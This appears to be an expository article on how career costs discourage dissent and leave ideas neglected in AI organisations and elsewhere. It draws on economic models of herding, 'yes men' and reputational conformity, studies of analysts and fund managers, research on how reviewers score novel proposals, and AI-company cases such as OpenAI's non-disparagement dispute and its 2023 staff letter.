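# Career costs of dissent and the value of neglected ideas in AI organisations

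## What counts as dissent, a neglected idea and a career cost

People who openly disagree with their organisation can lose pay, position or standing, and the prospect of that loss keeps others from speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have forbidden him to criticise the company for the rest of his life after he left. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

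Dissent means openly proposing, objecting to or disclosing something against the prevailing view of one's organisation or field. Doubts kept to oneself do not count. A career cost is anything a person loses by dissenting, such as a job, pay, a promotion, reputation, access to people and information, or influence over later decisions. The risk of loss matters as well as the loss itself. Kokotajlo risked the money and kept it, but any colleague thinking of following him would have had to consider the possibility of losing theirs.

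To say that someone harmed their career "by dissenting" is to claim that the dissent caused the harm, and the parties often dispute this. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger legal protection, remark that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI and three safety researchers it dismissed that autumn also gave different reasons for the dismissals. Any count of known cases therefore includes some doubtful ones, and it leaves out people who kept quiet because they feared for their careers.

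A neglected idea is a proposal that gets little money, staff or attention relative to what it might be worth. A project with a hundred staff can therefore be neglected if it merits many more, and not every project without staff is neglected. Neglect and dissent often go together, but an idea may also be neglected because nobody has got round to it, in which case raising it offends no one.

### Proposing, objecting and disclosing

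Someone who proposes an unusual project asks for money or time without accusing anyone. If the project fails, the usual harm is a reputation for poor judgement. Someone who objects to a decision tells a superior, often one who controls her pay, that he is wrong. Someone who discloses a danger outside the organisation may also break a confidentiality agreement, and can rarely return to the same job on the same terms.

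Organisational psychologists divide workplace speech in a similar way. Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh, in work summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013), distinguish "promotive" voice, which offers new ideas for improvement, from "prohibitive" voice, which raises concerns about harmful practices. They found that psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without punishment, is more closely linked to raising problems than to making suggestions, a result Morrison highlighted in her review *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014). This fits the idea that objecting feels riskier than proposing, but it does not measure how often employers punish either.

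Claims about disclosure outside the organisation need their own evidence, because findings about why employees do or don't speak to their managers may not apply to an engineer who is thinking of calling a regulator. Morrison's later review of 158 papers, *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (2022), defines voice as informal upward communication meant to bring about improvement, and deliberately excludes external whistleblowing.

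Most researchers who study whistleblowing start from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), which defines it as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone who may be able to act. Both a report to an internal safety board and a call to a journalist can meet that definition. For AI the definition needs to be broader, because the feared harm may involve no wrongdoing yet. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A whistleblower here is therefore a person who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation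 to someone able to act on it.

Some definitions of whistleblowing also require that the whistleblower suffer as a result of the disclosure, as De Maria's does in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (2008). All whistleblowers suffer under that definition, so it can't be used to find out how many do. De Maria's distinction between whistleblowers, who act alone, and protesters, who act as a group, is more helpful. A thousand people who sign an open letter share a risk that one employee writing a memo would bear alone.

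### Private cost and shared benefit

The basic problem is that the speaker bears the career cost of speaking up, while the benefit goes to everyone the idea or warning helps, including those who said nothing.

Suppose 200 people own a company in equal shares, and one of them, an engineer, has an unusual idea. A trial would cost the company $200,000. The idea has a 10% chance of working, in which case it earns $10 million. Otherwise it earns nothing, and the engineer misses a promotion worth $40,000 to her.

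| | The engineer | All 200 owners together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected earnings from the idea | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of the trial | −$1,000 | −$200,000 |
| Expected career loss | −$36,000 | −$36,000 |
| Total | −$32,000 | $764,000 |

The owners as a group should want to hear the idea, and the engineer should keep it to herself. In general, let *p* be the chance of success, *B* the earnings from success, *K* the cost of the trial, *C* the career loss after a failure and *n* the number of owners. The group gains if

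*pB* − *K* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0,

while the engineer gains only if

(*pB* − *K*)/*n* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0.

Because the gain is divided by *n*, the engineer benefits from a trial only if its success would earn more than $74 million, whereas the group benefits above $2.36 million, with the other numbers fixed. Any project between those two figures is worth trying but goes unmentioned. If the benefit goes to the general public, as it would with a warning about a dangerous AI system, *n* is in the millions and the speaker's own share is almost zero.

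An idea is not necessarily more likely to be raised when more people have it. If ten engineers have the same idea, the company needs only one of them to speak up, and each would rather someone else did, which economists call free riding.

The company could close the gap by promising the engineer about $320,000 if the idea works, or by limiting her loss after a failure to about $4,400. The bonus is harder to arrange for an objection, because if the objection succeeds, the accident does not happen and nobody can point to what she prevented.

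The example leaves out what people gain privately from speaking. A successful proposer may get a promotion, and some people like a fight or the attention that comes with one. Albert Hirschman, the economist whose account of dissent comes next, conceded in a later essay on *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* that the cost of speaking up can turn into a benefit. For such people, the private gain from speaking can exceed the cost, so they may speak more than the group would want. Some cost is also useful because it discourages people from taking up everyone's time with proposals they barely believe in. The argument therefore supports lowering the cost for most speakers, but not to zero.

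### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how members or customers respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He thought economists paid too little attention to voice and political scientists too little to exit. He used "loyalty" for the attachment that leads some people to stay and argue when they could leave.

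Exit can weaken voice. When dissatisfied parents move their children from a public school to a private one, the school loses the people most likely to complain, and its officials may welcome having fewer complaints. An AI company that loses its most worried researchers could likewise become comfortable with less internal criticism.

The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had treated whether to leave and whether to speak as a single choice. People can stay and say nothing, and they can also speak as they leave. Jacob Coxon, for example, criticised Anthropic's safety practices when he resigned in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity in the company.

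But a threat to leave can strengthen voice. The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder modelled this as a game in 2017, which the article *Taking Voice Seriously* describes and criticises. A government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, complain or put up with it. The government gives way only if it would lose more from the citizen's departure than from conceding, and if the citizen would lose less by leaving than by putting up with the loss. If the citizen would lose more by leaving, the threat is a bluff. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Because the family could move its money abroad, Swedish governments, even Social Democratic ones, kept taxes on invested capital low without the family having to say much.

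OpenAI's staff made a threat of this kind in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the decision. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors left. The threat met both conditions, since the company was worth little without its staff and the staff had somewhere to go. But investors were also trying to bring Altman back, as South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported. The episode is also poor evidence of what one employee can do, because 97% of the workforce made the threat together.

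Individual researchers have some leverage when they are scarce enough. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep such people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, and employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. It is hard to tell how much of this the researchers caused. OpenAI attributes its policy positions to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were also responding to a political backlash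 against AI.

*Taking Voice Seriously* accepts that people who can leave easily have power, but argues that people who cannot leave can have it too, because they have a strong reason to organise. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, citizens cannot stop drinking it, so they may protest together. On this account, people are weakest when leaving is possible but difficult, because some leave one by one and those who remain are too few or too loosely connected to act. Many AI employees may be in that position. A famous researcher with rival offers can credibly threaten to leave, but a junior colleague with unvested equity would lose a great deal by leaving and might not be missed.

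### Who can dismiss, defund or exclude whom

Executives at an AI company can dismiss employees, who may also lose equity under their contracts. The board can dismiss the executives, but that power may be weak when staff and investors both oppose its use, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. The company also has power over people it does not employ, such as outside evaluators. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, needs access to the company's systems and staff, and the company can refuse it.

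Policy institutes, which research and recommend laws and regulations, depend on donors and government officials. A director can dismiss an analyst, but donors can defund the whole institute and officials can stop inviting its staff to meetings. An analyst with an unpopular proposal may therefore risk her colleagues' salaries as well as her own, and a director who privately agrees with her still has a reason to hold her back.

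In a grant-making foundation, a programme officer typically recommends grants and a board or a major donor approves them. The officer risks his standing with the board when he backs an unusual proposal. Applicants, whom the foundation does not employ, risk their funding. Where a field has only a few funders, one refusal can end a project, and the applicant may never learn whether her views contributed to the decision.

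In government, job security varies more with rank. Political appointees generally keep their posts only as long as their superiors want them. James Mattis served two years as US defense secretary under Donald Trump before resigning over disagreements with the president. Adelman opens *Listen Closely*, an essay on Hirschman's book, with this case. Permanent officials are usually harder to dismiss, though a supervisor can still reassign them or exclude them from meetings. US federal employees also have legal protection when they disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Sayidali and colleagues note that this protection does not extend to the staff of private AI companies.

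### Ideas neglected for good reason

An idea can also be neglected because it is bad. If the engineer's chance of success were 1% instead of 10%, the trial would have expected earnings of $100,000 and cost $200,000, so her silence would save the owners money. An outsider would see an untried project in both cases. People may have rejected the idea years ago without recording why, or its advocates may be counting the benefits but not the harm to others.

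Warnings can be mistaken too. *The Sound of Silence*, a review of whistleblowing research from Canada's public-sector integrity office, assumes that all the complaints it discusses are warranted. That is reasonable when studying retaliation, but a manager who receives an objection cannot assume it is warranted, and she has to decide before anyone knows who is right.

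## Why concern for reputation pushes people toward the consensus

The engineer in the example above kept her idea to herself because she would lose a promotion if a trial failed. Her employer could withhold the promotion without being vindictive, because nobody can observe ability directly and employers have to infer it from what people choose and how their choices turn out. A mistake that one person made alone can be worse evidence of her ability than a mistake that everybody made. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the way that wanting to look able to future employers and funders affects people's present choices.

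### Working to look able

Bengt Holmström built the standard model of career concerns in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, which he first circulated in 1982 and published in revised form in 1999. A manager's output in a given year is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck:

*y* = *a* + *e* + *u*.

Employers see *y* but none of its parts. Neither the employers nor the manager knows her ability *a*, but they all start with the same estimate of it. Employers compete to hire her, so her pay each year equals the output they expect from her.

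After the first year, employers correct their estimate of her ability by a fraction *w* of any surprise in her output, where

*w* = var(*a*) / (var(*a*) + var(*u*)).

If ability and luck vary equally, *w* is one half. An extra $1,000 of output then adds $500 to the estimate and to next year's pay, so the manager has a reason to work hard even without a bonus. Employers expect this effort and subtract it from her output when they judge her ability. If she made no effort, they would still subtract what they expected and so underestimate her ability. The incentive weakens as her record grows. After eight years of results, one more year moves the estimate by only a tenth of the surprise.

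Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, found mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and stated the assumptions about the cost of effort that some of its results need. The results stayed qualitatively the same.

In this basic model, concern for reputation is useful because it motivates the manager to work. Problems arise when she also chooses which project to back. More effort always raises output, but the project that makes her look able may not be the one that earns the most.

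### Two managers and one shared signal

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, used career concerns to explain herding, which means following others' choices despite private information that points elsewhere. In their model, two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Able managers have useful private information about whether the investment will pay. The others have only noise but can't tell it from useful information, so no manager knows whether he is able. Each manager cares only about employers' opinion of him, which they revise after seeing both decisions and how the investment turned out.

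Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that able managers tend to see the same evidence. When something unexpected happens, two good analysts who read the same reports will both be wrong, while two poor analysts make unrelated mistakes.

Suppose success and failure are equally likely beforehand, and each manager is able with probability one half. Able managers share one signal that is right 75% of the time. The others see independent coin flips. If both managers follow their own signals, 32 pairs of managers would on average divide like this:

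| | Both right | Both wrong | Only the second right | Only the second wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both able | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first able | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the second able | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither able | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second manager able | 9 of 14 (64%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

In the row where only the first manager is able, his signal is right in 6 of the 8 pairs. The second manager's signal is a coin flip, so it is right in 3 of those 6 pairs and in 1 of the other 2. The bottom row gives the share of each column's pairs in which the second manager is able.

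A manager looks better when the other manager made the same choice, whether it proves right or wrong. If a manager is right, the estimated chance that he or she is able is 64% when the other was also right and 50% when the other was wrong. If a manager is wrong, the chance is 50% when the other was also wrong and only 17% when the other was right. Two able managers never disagree in this example, so a disagreement proves that at least one of them is not able, and even the one who turns out right may have been lucky.

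The second manager has seen the first invest, but his own signal is against it. If the first manager turns out to be right, the second's reputation ends at 64% if he agreed and 17% if he disagreed. If the first turns out to be wrong, it ends at 50% either way. Keynes remarked in 1936 that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. In this example the two are equally good for the second manager's reputation, but he still has every reason to agree, because agreeing leaves him better off if the first manager is right.

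Because the two signals conflict, he thinks each outcome equally likely. Following his own signal gives him an expected reputation of 33%, the average of 17% and 50%. Copying gives him 57% as long as observers believe he is following his own signal, but they will soon work out that he isn't. Once they expect him to agree regardless of his signal, his agreement gives them no new information and his reputation stays at 50%. He therefore keeps copying even after everyone understands what he is doing, because 50% is still higher than the 33% he could expect from disagreeing honestly.

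The people who rely on the managers lose information. If both managers reported honestly, they would be right 70% of the time when they agreed (14 pairs out of 20). When the second manager always copies the first, they agree every time and are right only 62.5% of the time, the same as the first manager alone. An investor who treats the second endorsement as independent confirmation is overconfident.

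The example also covers cases in which nobody learns who was right, as when a company heeds an objection and cancels a launch. Observers can then judge the second manager only by whether she agreed with the first. The second manager is able in 12 of the 20 pairs that agree (60%) and in 4 of the 12 that disagree (33%). Someone whose warning can't be checked is therefore certain to lose reputation by disagreeing, with no chance that a good result will restore her to 50%.

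All this depends on the second manager knowing what the first one chose. If a committee collects written opinions before anyone speaks, members have no stated position to copy, though they may still guess what the chair thinks.

### Copying when the evidence is independent

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in a special case. When success and failure are equally likely beforehand and the managers' signals are independent, two opposite signals cancel and the second manager has no reason to prefer either choice, but any difference in the initial odds breaks the tie.

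Suppose the investment initially has a 55% chance of success, and keep the other numbers, but let able managers see independent evidence. A manager who follows his signal now has a 60% chance of being able if he turns out right and 33% if he turns out wrong, whatever the other did. The first manager gets a good signal and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which cancels the first manager's good one, so the chance of success is back at 55%. The second manager still invests, because investing gives him an expected reputation of 48% and refusing gives him 45%.

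That may be a bad decision for the owners. If success earns $1 million and failure loses $1.5 million, the first manager's investment had an expected gain of $177,000, but the second manager's has an expected loss of $125,000. He wants to be right more often than not, and does not care that failure loses more than success earns.

People also copy others because they treat earlier choices as evidence, which has nothing to do with reputation. In models that Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published in 1992, investors spend their own money and learn from what earlier investors chose. Once enough of them have made the same choice, that evidence outweighs anything one more investor knows, so she copies them. Such an investor would have turned down the second project above, because she would bear the loss herself. Protecting people's careers does not reduce this kind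 of conformity, which rests on a sincere belief that others know better.

Reputational herding is stronger when able managers see the same evidence, and in one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's cases even managers with proof stay silent. Suppose able managers find conclusive evidence 30% of the time and others 20%, and able managers again see the same things. The first manager has backed a project, and the second then finds proof that it will fail. If she reveals it, the market's estimate of the chance that she is able falls from 50% to 44%, even though events will show she was right. If she agrees with the first manager and both turn out to be wrong, it rises to 51%. Two able managers would both have found the proof, so her having it alone suggests to observers that one of them is not able. The proof does little to show that she is the able one, because able managers find proof only slightly more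 often than others.

If able managers found proof 60% of the time, speaking up would raise her reputation to 67%. She is most likely to keep quiet when the first manager has a high reputation and when finding proof depends more on luck than on skill. The model leaves out any gratitude her employer might feel for the money she saved.

### Supervisors who pay for agreement

Scharfstein and Stein's model concerns reputation in an outside job market, but most employees answer to one supervisor. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) examines what happens when a firm can't measure performance objectively and has to rely on the supervisor's opinion.

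Suppose an analyst must judge whether a product will sell. The supervisor's own view is right 70% of the time. An analyst who studies the question is right 80% of the time, and one who guesses is right 50%. The firm can't wait for the sales figures, so it pays a bonus when the analyst's report matches the supervisor's view. An analyst who guesses earns the bonus half the time. One who studies and reports honestly earns it 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so the bonus rewards study. But an analyst who can tell what the supervisor thinks nine times out of ten can earn it 90% of the time by repeating that view, without studying the question.

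In Prendergast's account, workers conform even though their supervisor has no vanity and would prefer the truth. They conform because the firm needs to motivate them and can judge their work only against somebody's opinion. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, and that conformity tends to make firms centralise decisions.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that firms can get both effort and truthful reports from a worker by using what they call integrity contracts. Their result undermines the claim that conformity is inevitable. It offers less reassurance to an employee whose supervisor decides her promotion on general impressions, because she has no such contract.

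### Keeping a benchmark

Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, explained why managers may refuse a new method even when it is better than the standard one, with at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of profit. An employer judges a manager by comparing her with others using the same method, so a bad year for the whole industry doesn't count against her. A manager who adopts the new method has few or no peers, so her employer can't separate her ability from the luck of the method.

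Suppose a company dismisses managers whose measured performance falls below a certain line, and one manager's true ability puts her 4 points above it. If she uses the standard method, her measured performance varies by luck with a standard deviation of 3 points, and she has a 9% chance of dismissal. If she uses a new method, the standard deviation is 5 points and the chance is 21%. Even if the new method earns more, the employer credits the extra profit to the method, and she bears the added risk of dismissal.

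A manager 15 points above the line is safe with either method, so she can innovate. One 4 points below it has a 9% chance of survival with the standard method and 21% with the new one, so she should choose the new one. The competent people in the middle are the most likely to refuse the innovation, and they may be most of the staff.

Managers in Zwiebel's model know something about their own ability, unlike those in Scharfstein and Stein's, and they don't have to copy anyone's opinion. The result depends on a sharp drop in pay, such as from dismissal, when performance looks poor. Without that drop, a manager would have less reason to fear an inaccurate measurement. An unusual research project has a similar disadvantage, because a supervisor can compare a researcher on a well-established topic with a dozen colleagues, but can't do the same for someone who is the only person working on her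 topic.

### Advisers who fear looking biased

People can also conform to protect a reputation for good motives. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the official she advises wants but still has a reason to lie to him. One of the paper's examples is a Cold War foreign-policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want people to think her soft on communism.

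Suppose the official initially thinks better relations with Cuba are as likely to help his country as to harm it. The adviser's private information is right 75% of the time. Half of all advisers are honest and the other half are biased. The biased ones recommend better relations every time if they care about the present decision as much as the next one. The official can't tell which kind he has.

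If the adviser recommends against better relations, the official knows that she is honest, and lowers his estimate that better relations would help from 50% to 25%. If she recommends them, he raises it only to 58%, because a biased adviser would have said the same. Later he finds out whether better relations would have helped. If she recommended them and was right, she still loses standing, because the chance that she is honest falls from 50% to 43%. If she was wrong, it falls to 20%.

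An honest adviser may care about this loss even if she has no interest in pay or status. With a perfect reputation, her next recommendation in favour of a policy of this kind would raise the official's estimate to 75%, but with a reputation of 43%, it would raise the estimate only to 57%. She can therefore tell herself that lying now will give her more influence when she tells the truth later.

With these numbers she tells the truth unless the later decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. Above that level, honest advisers begin to hide their views, and if the later decision matters enough, no adviser's recommendation carries any information. The official stops listening because he knows that every adviser would say the same thing, so an adviser who conforms to gain influence can end up losing it. But Morris's model guarantees that recommendations become completely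 uninformative only when the present decision is fairly unimportant compared with the later one, which limits the damage.

In Morris's analysis, biased advisers who fear for their reputation give less biased advice, and the official learns something about whom to trust. These gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, so Morris did not conclude that officials should ignore their advisers' motives.

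His result requires that everyone knows which way a biased adviser would lean. In the simple version, with two possible recommendations, an honest adviser can tell the truth if advisers might be biased in either direction. The result also requires that the adviser can't prove what she knows. If an engineer at an AI company recommends delaying a launch, her colleagues may suspect that she wants to delay every launch. She is in a stronger position if she can show them a reproducible test failure than if she only has a bad feeling about the model.

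### When contradicting people looks able

Managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model do not know how good they are. A manager who knows she is good wants others to know it too, and she can show confidence in her own information by contradicting everyone else. In *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) found that managers who know nothing about their own ability herd, while those who know enough about it disagree too often, which economists call anti-herding.

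In the two-manager example with equal odds and shared evidence, each manager might also have a private hint about whether he is able. By Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, a second manager with an encouraging hint will contradict the first, rather than agree insincerely, if the hint puts his own chance of being able above 67%. The threshold falls to 53% if able managers see independent evidence. But once contradiction is taken as a sign of confidence, some managers with discouraging hints also contradict to appear able, so some of the disagreement is insincere.

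Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, found that concern for reputation can make the same person overreact to new information early in a career and underreact to it later. In their model, a manager adjusts an investment each year as she learns more, and wants to look like a fast learner. Fast learners react more strongly to new information because theirs is better. Early on, the manager therefore exaggerates what she has learned and makes large changes. Later, a large change would amount to admitting that her earlier information was poor, so she sticks to her course even when new evidence is against it.

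A decision maker can also try to show her ability by contradicting her advisers. Levy (2004), in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, found that decision makers who care about their reputation contradict recommendations and other public information too often. Some refuse to consult anyone even when advice is free, since a good decision made without help is better evidence of ability. Advisers anticipate this and slant their recommendations to compensate, even if they care only about the outcome. An earlier version, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000), obtained these results without assuming that decision makers and advisers compete for pay or a future job.

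Whether concern for reputation leads people to agree or disagree with the consensus depends heavily on what they know about their own ability. A newcomer who is unsure of hers has good reason to agree, while an established researcher with a string of successes can gain by dissenting. It also depends on what the audience is judging. Disagreement can show skill to people who wonder whether the speaker is clever, but it doesn't reassure people who wonder whether she is on their side. And if the audience fires people for poor results, those with something to lose will avoid standing out, however clever it might make them look.

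Anti-herding is a reason for managers to be somewhat cautious about unconventional proposals. The proposer may believe in the idea, or may hope that seeming original will lead to a promotion.

### Stock analysts and fund managers

Economists have tested these models mostly in finance, where they can observe forecasts, portfolios, results and job changes for large numbers of people. Similar behaviour alone proves little, because fifty funds that sell the same shares in the same week may all have reacted to the same news. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, reviewed how well studies had dealt with this problem. The more persuasive studies test whether employers punish people who stand out, and whether the people with the most to fear from this are the least likely to do so.

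Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, followed analysts who predict companies' earnings. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Among analysts of similar accuracy, inexperienced ones were also more likely to lose their jobs for bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as the herding models predict. They might do that simply because they trust other people's forecasts more than their own, as in the 1992 models of copying for information, but that would not explain why they were more likely than equally accurate veterans to lose their jobs for bold forecasts.

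Fund managers show a similar pattern. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) used data from 1992 to 1994 and found that job loss depended more on performance for younger managers than for older ones. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less unsystematic risk, the kind that makes a fund's return differ from the market's. This caution made sense if a bad year could end their careers, though the data do not show how the same managers would have invested if their employers had been less quick to fire them.

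Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified analysts' forecasts as bold or herding. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate in the past, worked for a large brokerage or had more experience, and less likely if they covered many industries. This fits the idea that people depart from the consensus once they and their employers have good evidence of their ability. It fits less well with Prendergast and Stole's model, in which younger managers are more impetuous, but that model concerns how a manager revises her own investment, which is not quite the same as an analyst's distance from the consensus.

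If able people tend to go against the crowd, those who do so should get better results. Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill*, measured how closely each mutual fund followed the recent trades of other institutions. The funds that followed the crowd earned over 2% a year less than those that went against it. Contrarian funds also did better on shares that institutions traded little, and they could anticipate the crowd's trades, so the gap did not come merely from betting against popular shares. The gap was larger among managers with stronger career concerns. Skilled managers may go against the crowd because they are skilled, so a weak manager would not necessarily gain 2% a year by doing the same, and may be wise to follow.

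Finance is also an unusually favourable place for dissenters to prove themselves, because an earnings forecast can be checked against actual earnings within months. A researcher with an unconventional programme may wait years for a result, and evaluators may mark her proposal down at the start simply because it is unfamiliar.

Even when results came quickly, employers favoured departures from the consensus that could make them money. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. Brokerages earn money when investors buy shares and from underwriting, which means helping companies sell new shares to the public. For analysts covering companies their own firm had underwritten, accuracy mattered less and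 optimism mattered more. The same shift occurred across the industry during the stock-market boom of the time.

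## Why evaluators mark down unfamiliar proposals

An engineer who is willing to risk her promotion still needs someone to approve the $200,000 for a trial. In a company, that is usually a manager or a panel. In science, it is often a group of other researchers who score the proposal (peer review). Many reviewers work anonymously and lose little if a project fails, so they have less reason to protect their reputations by following the crowd. Some studies still find that reviewers give very novel proposals lower marks. It is harder to establish whether those marks are too low, because a new idea may really be less likely to work.

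### Measuring novelty

To test whether reviewers undervalue novelty, researchers need a measure of it that doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions. The most common method is to count unusual combinations of keywords. The US National Library of Medicine labels medical papers with standard keywords, and a librarian can label a grant proposal in the same way. A proposal with 12 keywords contains 66 pairs. If 33 of those pairs have never appeared together in an earlier paper, half of the proposal's combinations are new. The method doesn't consider whether a combination makes sense, so a proposal that combines unrelated topics for no good reason would also count as very novel.

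Reviewers asked to rate a paper's novelty may call it novel because they think it is good. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, asked reviewers for novelty ratings in 2022 and 2023. From these, Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, selected papers whose reviewers agreed that novelty was very high or very low. The high-novelty papers were almost the same set as the accepted papers, with a match of 93.5% for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty. One automated measure matched the reviewers' ratings well but failed a basic test, in which adding an exact copy of a paper to the earlier work used for comparison should have lowered the paper's novelty score.

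Some researchers define novelty partly by the reviewers' verdict. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), which tests language models as judges of novelty, counts an ICLR paper as highly novel only if the conference accepted it and its ratings were in the top tenth for its area. Nobody could use that definition to test whether reviewers reject novel papers, because it excludes every rejected paper.

### A randomised test with medical researchers

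Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, on a scale from 1 to 10. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. Because proposals were assigned at random, differences between them can't explain a consistent gap between specialists' and outsiders' scores.

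The reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away, a substantial gap given that the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults, because a proposal's technical problems are less obvious to outsiders than its promised benefits. The reviewers do not seem to have been protecting their own territory, since they were not hardest on proposals that were both close to their field and very novel.

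ICLR reviews are consistent with this. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that more confident reviewers wrote longer lists of weaknesses and gave lower ratings. This is only a correlation, and some of those reviewers may have been confident because the paper was obviously poor.

But in an earlier study of committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, Danielle Li found that the committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their members' work. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, as Boudreau and colleagues point out, so members could speak up for research they knew.

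Specialists' harshness puts an unusual proposal at a disadvantage when they review it and outsiders review its competitors. If outsiders review the unusual proposal, it may even benefit from their generosity. The specialists may also be right. In the medical school's competition, they seemed to distinguish more finely among the best proposals when scoring them.

A proposal can be unfamiliar to a particular reviewer without being new to science. Boudreau and colleagues measured newness to the medical literature separately, by counting keyword pairs, and found that it lowered scores overall. A little novelty helped, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly worse. A straight line fitted to the scores falls by 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposal.

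This second estimate is weaker because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. It uses the 689 scores for proposals from within the university, where the researchers could adjust for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as the proposal's length. They acknowledged that very novel proposals might truly have worse prospects.

### Company panels and limited time

*Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) studied all 556 research and development proposals that employees of a large engineering consultancy submitted between 2006 and 2008. Panels of senior staff fully funded 244 proposals, partly funded 186 and gave no money to the other 126. A proposal counted as novel if it combined keywords that no employee had combined in the company's directory of expertise, so the idea had to be new to the firm but not necessarily to the world.

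Panels were most generous when about a quarter of a proposal's keyword pairs were new, and 39% of proposals were more novel than that. The estimates imply a modest penalty for these proposals. One more novel than 90% of the others received at most 7 percentage points less of its requested funding than one at the level panels favoured most. The penalty was nearly as large for a rather conventional proposal, at the 25th percentile of novelty.

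Panels were less willing to fund novelty when they had more proposals to read. They handled 44 at a time on average, and sometimes as many as 118. In one panel, whose agenda the researchers could reconstruct, novel proposals did worse when they came up late in a meeting. Panels whose members had more varied expertise tolerated more novelty. This suggests that highly novel proposals take more effort to understand, and that panels don't make that effort when they are tired or their expertise is narrow.

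Reputation may also have mattered, because everyone in the company could see each panel's decisions. Applicants who shared an office with a panel member had an advantage with conventional proposals, but this advantage shrank as proposals became more novel. ESMT Berlin's *The biases that keep good R&D projects from getting funded* suggests that panel members wanted to avoid accusations of favouritism, or feared for their own reputations if a risky project from their office failed.

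The study covers one firm and mostly small projects, with an average award of under $25,000 in 2008. Criscuolo and colleagues also had no data on how the projects turned out, so they couldn't tell whether the panels were rejecting good ideas.

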